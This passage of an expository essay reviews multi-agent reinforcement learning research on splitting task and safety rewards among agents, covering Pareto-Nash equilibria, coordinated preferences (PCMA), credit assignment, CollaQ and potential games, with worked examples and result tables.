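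### Equilibria that everybody could improve on

When agents have several objectives, researchers often look for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, define it as a set of policies from which no agent, by changing its own policy alone, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that in any finite game with a fixed number of steps, the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when each agent maximises some weighted sum of its objectives, with positive weights that can differ between agents.

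The condition that all weights are above zero rules out a complete split of the reward, where one agent gets only the task term and another only the safety term. Suppose a delivery robot with no weight on harm has two routes that both earn a task reward of 10, one doing a harm of 4 and the other a harm of 1. The robot has no reason to prefer the safer route, but even a tiny weight on harm would make it take that route. Lin and colleagues show that zero weights guarantee only a weaker equilibrium, in which no agent can improve all of its objectives at once.

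Even a full Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome for the team. An example comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1, written μ1 and μ2, and add some random noise to it when they act. The team's average returns on its two objectives are

R1 = 0.577 · exp(−(μ1 − 1)²/4 − (μ2 − 1)²/6)

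R2 = 0.471 · exp(−(μ1 + 1)²/6 − (μ2 + 1)²/3)

Raising either number always increases R1 and reduces R2. An agent acting alone therefore can't improve one objective without worsening the other, so every pair of numbers is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But if both agents change their numbers, from (0, 0) to (1/4, −1/4), R1 rises by 1.6% and R2 by 5.3%.

The joint move works because each agent is better placed to serve a different objective. In proportional terms, a small increase in μ1 from (0, 0) raises R1 by half the increase and lowers R2 by a third of it. A small decrease in μ2 raises R2 by two thirds of the decrease and lowers R1 by a third of it. When both agents move, both objectives rise overall.

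The formulas also show that agent 1 stays at (0, 0) if it puts a weight of about 0.33 on R1 and the rest on R2, while agent 2 stays if it puts about 0.60 on R1. Each agent thus gives too little weight to the objective it is better placed to serve. The different weights cause the inefficiency in this example, because agents with the same weights could not be stuck at (0, 0). Any small move that improved both objectives would also raise their shared total, and at least one agent could then raise it alone.

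### Learning which agent should get which weights

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue for different weights, as long as the agents coordinate them. They describe two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both give most weight to speed, they may crash, and if both give most weight to safety, they may both wait. It would be better for one to yield and the other to go.

In their method, PCMA, all agents share a team reward, such as 1 for winning a game. Each agent also gets individual rewards for things like speed or safety, and a list of weights, called its preference, for combining them. The agent maximises

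team reward + weighted sum of its individual rewards

A second network, the planner, takes the agent's current observation as input and samples the agent's weights from a learned distribution. Training rewards the planner for improving the team's results, with a bonus for giving different agents different weights. The individual rewards have a small coefficient, 0.1 or 0.2, so that they guide the agents without outweighing the team reward. The weights therefore serve to increase the team reward and don't measure how much anybody values safety.

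Wang and colleagues work through a small game in which the best team return is −1.5. If both agents have the same weights, they reach −1.5625 at best. With weights of (3/4, 1/4) for one agent and (1/4, 3/4) for the other, they reach −1.5. If the two agents swap those weights, the return drops to −1.75, so unequal weights can give a lower return than equal ones when they are assigned to the wrong agents.

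The team return in this game has a single peak, though, and no other local optimum. Agents that followed the team reward alone would also reach −1.5. With equal weights, the individual rewards pull agents away from that peak, and the coordinated weights cancel this effect.

The paper's main theorem is also about the speed of learning. It gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the team return, and part of that bound grows with the differences between the agents' weights. The theorem assumes that each agent puts extra weight on the individual rewards whose pursuit helps the team most. This assumption fails at a smooth local optimum of the team return, because the team's gradient is zero there and no small change in any individual reward's direction helps the team. The theorem therefore does not apply to escaping from such a point.

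The experiments compared PCMA with three standard multi-agent methods, which gave every agent equal weights on its individual rewards. The table shows the success rates of PCMA and the best of the three on each task, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Best standard method | PCMA |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 80% | 100% |
| Four predators catch two prey safely | 91% | 96% |
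| Four drones catch a target | 87% | 94% |
| StarCraft battle, map 3m | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft battle, map 2s3z | 97% | 100% |
| StarCraft battle, map 8m | 80% | 87% |

Three seeds are few for gaps this small. On the last map, the standard deviation of the best standard method was 16 percentage points. In a task where three walkers carry a package, PCMA covered a distance of 93.6, compared with 75.0 for the best alternative, but the standard deviations were 31 and 21.

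The landmark task has the clearest result. One individual reward is for being close to landmark 1, and the other is for being close to landmark 2. With equal weights, every point on the straight line between the landmarks earns the same individual reward, so neither agent gains individual reward by choosing one landmark over the other. The learned weights sent one agent to each landmark. This division of labour is useful, but it is not a trade-off between a task and harm.

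Wang and colleagues used the same task to test parts of the method. They compared the learned weights with random ones and with a version that forced both agents to use the average of their weights, and concluded that learned coordination matters as well as variety. A moderate bonus for variety sped up early learning, while a large one slowed it down. Training became unstable when the coefficient on the individual rewards was 0.5.

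Their most safety-relevant experiment simulates the junction. Each car follows a fixed route and chooses only its speed, with no built-in right of way or collision avoidance. Cars from the north and east weight efficiency at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, and cars from the south and west do the reverse. This experiment used a variant of PCMA without the planner, built on SAC, a standard algorithm. One version let the weights adapt during training, and another also pushed the two groups' weights at least 0.25 apart.

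| Training | Cars that arrived | Cars that collided | Arrivals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, first set of runs | 68.6% | 31.4% | 1,692 |
| Different weights | 69.6% | 30.4% | 1,716 |
| SAC, second set of runs | 67.9% | 32.1% | 1,674 |
| Different weights, pushed apart | 68.0% | 23.3% | 1,192 |

Starting with different weights alone made almost no difference. Pushing the weights apart reduced collisions by about 9 percentage points, but the share of cars that arrived stayed the same and traffic flow fell by 29%. About 9% of the cars neither arrived nor collided, and were presumably still waiting when the simulation ended. The collision rate varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. A higher safety weight for every car might have produced a similar trade-off, but the experiment doesn't test that.

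*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) studies a related set-up in which each agent maximises a linear mix of the shared task reward and its own preference about how to do the task. Some mixes led to a higher task reward than training on the task reward alone. Individual preferences can therefore help a team even when the owner cares only about the task reward. The higher reward alone doesn't show whether the agents avoided a bad equilibrium or just learned faster.

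### Easier credit assignment

When a whole team receives a single shared reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused a good result, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. *Cooperation in MAL* (2023), a review of multi-agent learning, notes that individual rewards are easier to learn from but that games with individual rewards contain many sub-optimal equilibria. Splitting a team's reward may therefore make learning easier but increase the risk that the agents settle into one of these equilibria.

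Agents can sometimes work towards a shared goal without each learning from every other agent's reward. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) considers teams whose members each have a reward, while the goal is to maximise the sum. In its factory example, robot 1 puts wheels on a conveyor belt, robot 2 puts car bodies on it, and robot 3 assembles them. Robot 1 affects robot 3's reward but not robot 2's. Including robot 2's reward in robot 1's updates would only add noise, so the method leaves it out. A neural network estimates which agents affect which rewards at each moment.

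Suppose ten agents' rewards each add independent noise with a variance of 1, and one agent can affect only two of those rewards. Leaving out the other eight reduces the variance from 10 to 2. Freed and colleagues prove that leaving out rewards an agent can't affect doesn't change its average gradient. The agents therefore keep the same goal and local optima but get a clearer signal. Freed and colleagues report more stable learning and better final performance across a range of tasks.

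Another method estimates the returns from team and individual rewards separately. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, simulate four bodyguards protecting a VIP among ten bystanders. The team reward measures how well they shield the VIP, and each bodyguard loses a point for every step it spends too close to the VIP or too far away. The usual approach adds the two rewards with weights α and 1 − α. Sheikh and Bölöni instead train one network to predict the team's return and another for each bodyguard's own return. Each bodyguard then updates its policy along the sum of the two networks' gradients.

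The table compares the simplest version of their method with MADDPG, a standard multi-agent method trained on the mixed reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Scenario | Protection, mixed | Protection, separate | Distance, mixed | Distance, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −1.44 | −0.30 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −1.46 | −0.22 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −1.23 | −0.18 |
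| One unruly bystander | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.31 |

In the first three scenarios, separate estimates reduced the team's losses by 17% to 22% and nearly eliminated the losses for distance. The gains the paper emphasizes are much larger, but they include the effects of two other improvements to the learning algorithm. Sheikh and Bölöni's method removes α from the formula, which they say removes the need to choose it. However, adding the gradients with equal weight still sets an exchange rate between the rewards, which depends on the scale of each reward.

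Their two networks resemble the advisers inside a single agent and probably help for a similar reason. A bodyguard's distance from the VIP depends mainly on its own movements, so a small network that sees only that bodyguard's observations and action can learn to predict the penalty. The experiment doesn't show that separate estimates leave fewer bad equilibria.

Agents can also learn how to divide a common reward. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Reward Attribution Decomposition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that an agent in a team should concentrate on some rewards and leave others to its teammates. In one example, the red agent gets 10 points for an apple and 4 for a lemon, and the yellow agent specialises in lemons. Each agent would collect whatever is nearest if it were alone, but in a team it should leave the other's speciality to the other agent, even if it is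 closer.

Their method, CollaQ, gives each agent a Q-value with two parts:

Q = value when acting alone + adjustment for nearby teammates

An extra training term pushes the adjustment towards zero when no teammates are around, so that each part keeps its meaning. In StarCraft battles, CollaQ's win rates were around 30% higher than those of earlier methods on several hard maps. Removing the extra training term lowered win rates by 14% to 39%. A version that simply added two networks of similar size, without distinguishing their roles, did 17% to 47% worse, so a larger network doesn't explain the gain. CollaQ also performed better when the researchers added, removed or swapped units after training.

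All the agents in these battles have the same goal, and CollaQ changes how they represent it. CollaQ is good evidence for splitting the learning problem, but not for giving one agent the task and another the safety rules.

### When one agent pays for another's risks

Splitting task and safety between two agents can go wrong even if both learn perfectly. Suppose a company has a delivery robot rewarded only for pay and a guard robot rewarded only for preventing harm. The delivery robot can drive carefully or fast. The guard robot can stand at a school crossing, which prevents 2 units of harm, or escort the delivery robot, which prevents 3 of the 4 units that fast driving causes. The company values pay minus harm.

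| Delivery robot | Guard robot | Pay | Harm | Pay minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | School crossing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Careful | Escort | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Fast | School crossing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast | Escort | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The delivery robot always drives fast because that gives it a higher reward. The guard's best reply is to escort it, which results in 3 units of harm instead of 4 but leaves the children at the crossing unprotected. This is the only equilibrium. It would be the same if the owner valued a unit of harm at 100 times as much, because the owner's weight on harm doesn't appear in either robot's reward.

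The delivery robot has learned that driving fast earns it more reward, and the guard's help keeps some of the resulting harm off the company's records. The cautious agent bears the consequences of the other's recklessness, though the robot doesn't intend this. Something similar could happen at Wang and colleagues' junction, where the cars from the south and west always start with more weight on safety and may end up doing most of the waiting.

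If both robots instead received pay minus harm, careful driving with the guard at the crossing would be an equilibrium worth 8. But fast driving with an escort would still be an equilibrium, because the total would fall from 7 to 6 if either robot changed alone. A common reward makes the best outcome stable but doesn't guarantee that the robots will reach it, as in the climbing game.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) provide test environments for this kind of failure in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. Their benchmarks have several objectives, and some have several agents. They cover needs that have a best level (such as food), diminishing returns, sustainable use of resources and sharing. An agent can fail by pursuing one objective without limit, ignoring a safety constraint, or using up what others need. To test the proposal to split rewards, a researcher could train one team whose agents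 share the same weights and another whose agents have different weights. The researcher could then score both teams on every objective and for every agent, because a team total can hide a loss to one agent.

### When agents' incentives match the team's

Game theory offers a way to check incentives before training. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Potential Games*, study games where a single function, the potential Φ, tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. For agent 1 with actions a and a′, and agent 2 playing b, this means

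R1(a′, b) − R1(a, b) = Φ(a′, b) − Φ(a, b)

and the same holds for agent 2. This potential depends on the agents' joint actions, unlike the one in reward shaping. If the agents take turns improving their rewards, Φ rises every time, so in a finite game they must eventually reach an equilibrium. They can't chase each other in circles.

A game in which every agent has the same reward is a potential game, with that reward as Φ. The potential guarantees that agents improving their reward one at a time will eventually stop, but they may stop below the highest possible reward. In the climbing game, which is a potential game because its agents share one reward, they can stop at 7.

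For two agents, a potential exists if and only if both rewards have the same interaction for every pair of possible changes. The interaction measures how much the effect of one agent's change depends on the other's action:

interaction of R = R(a′, b′) − R(a, b′) − R(a′, b) + R(a, b)

For the delivery robot and the guard, pay has an interaction of 0 because the guard doesn't affect it. Minus harm has an interaction of −3 + 2 + 4 − 0 = 3, so the game has no potential.

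Suppose two agents each receive the team's total task reward minus the team's total harm, with harm weighted by w1 for one agent and w2 for the other. The interaction terms in their rewards differ by (w1 − w2) times the interaction term in harm, so a potential exists only if the weights are equal or the harm each agent does is independent of what the other does. Robots on separate streets might meet the second condition, but cars at a junction don't.

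Giving robots different weights can waste money even when they work on separate streets. Suppose two trips each do 1 unit of harm. A robot with w = 4 turns down the one that pays 3, while a robot with w = 1 accepts the one that pays 2. If they reversed both decisions, the company would earn 1 more for the same amount of harm. An owner with one view of how bad harm is should normally give every robot the same weight, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did when they trained both apple gatherers with the larger of the two calculated ethical weights.

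The agents can still have different rewards. The designer can give each one

reward of agent i = team objective + anything that agent i can't affect

The added part doesn't change what the agent gains from any action, so the team objective remains a potential. For the same reason, Freed and colleagues can remove irrelevant rewards without changing the goal. A designer could leave the car bodies out of the reward for the factory's wheel robot, but the rewards for the guard and the delivery robot must both include the full value of any harm they can influence.
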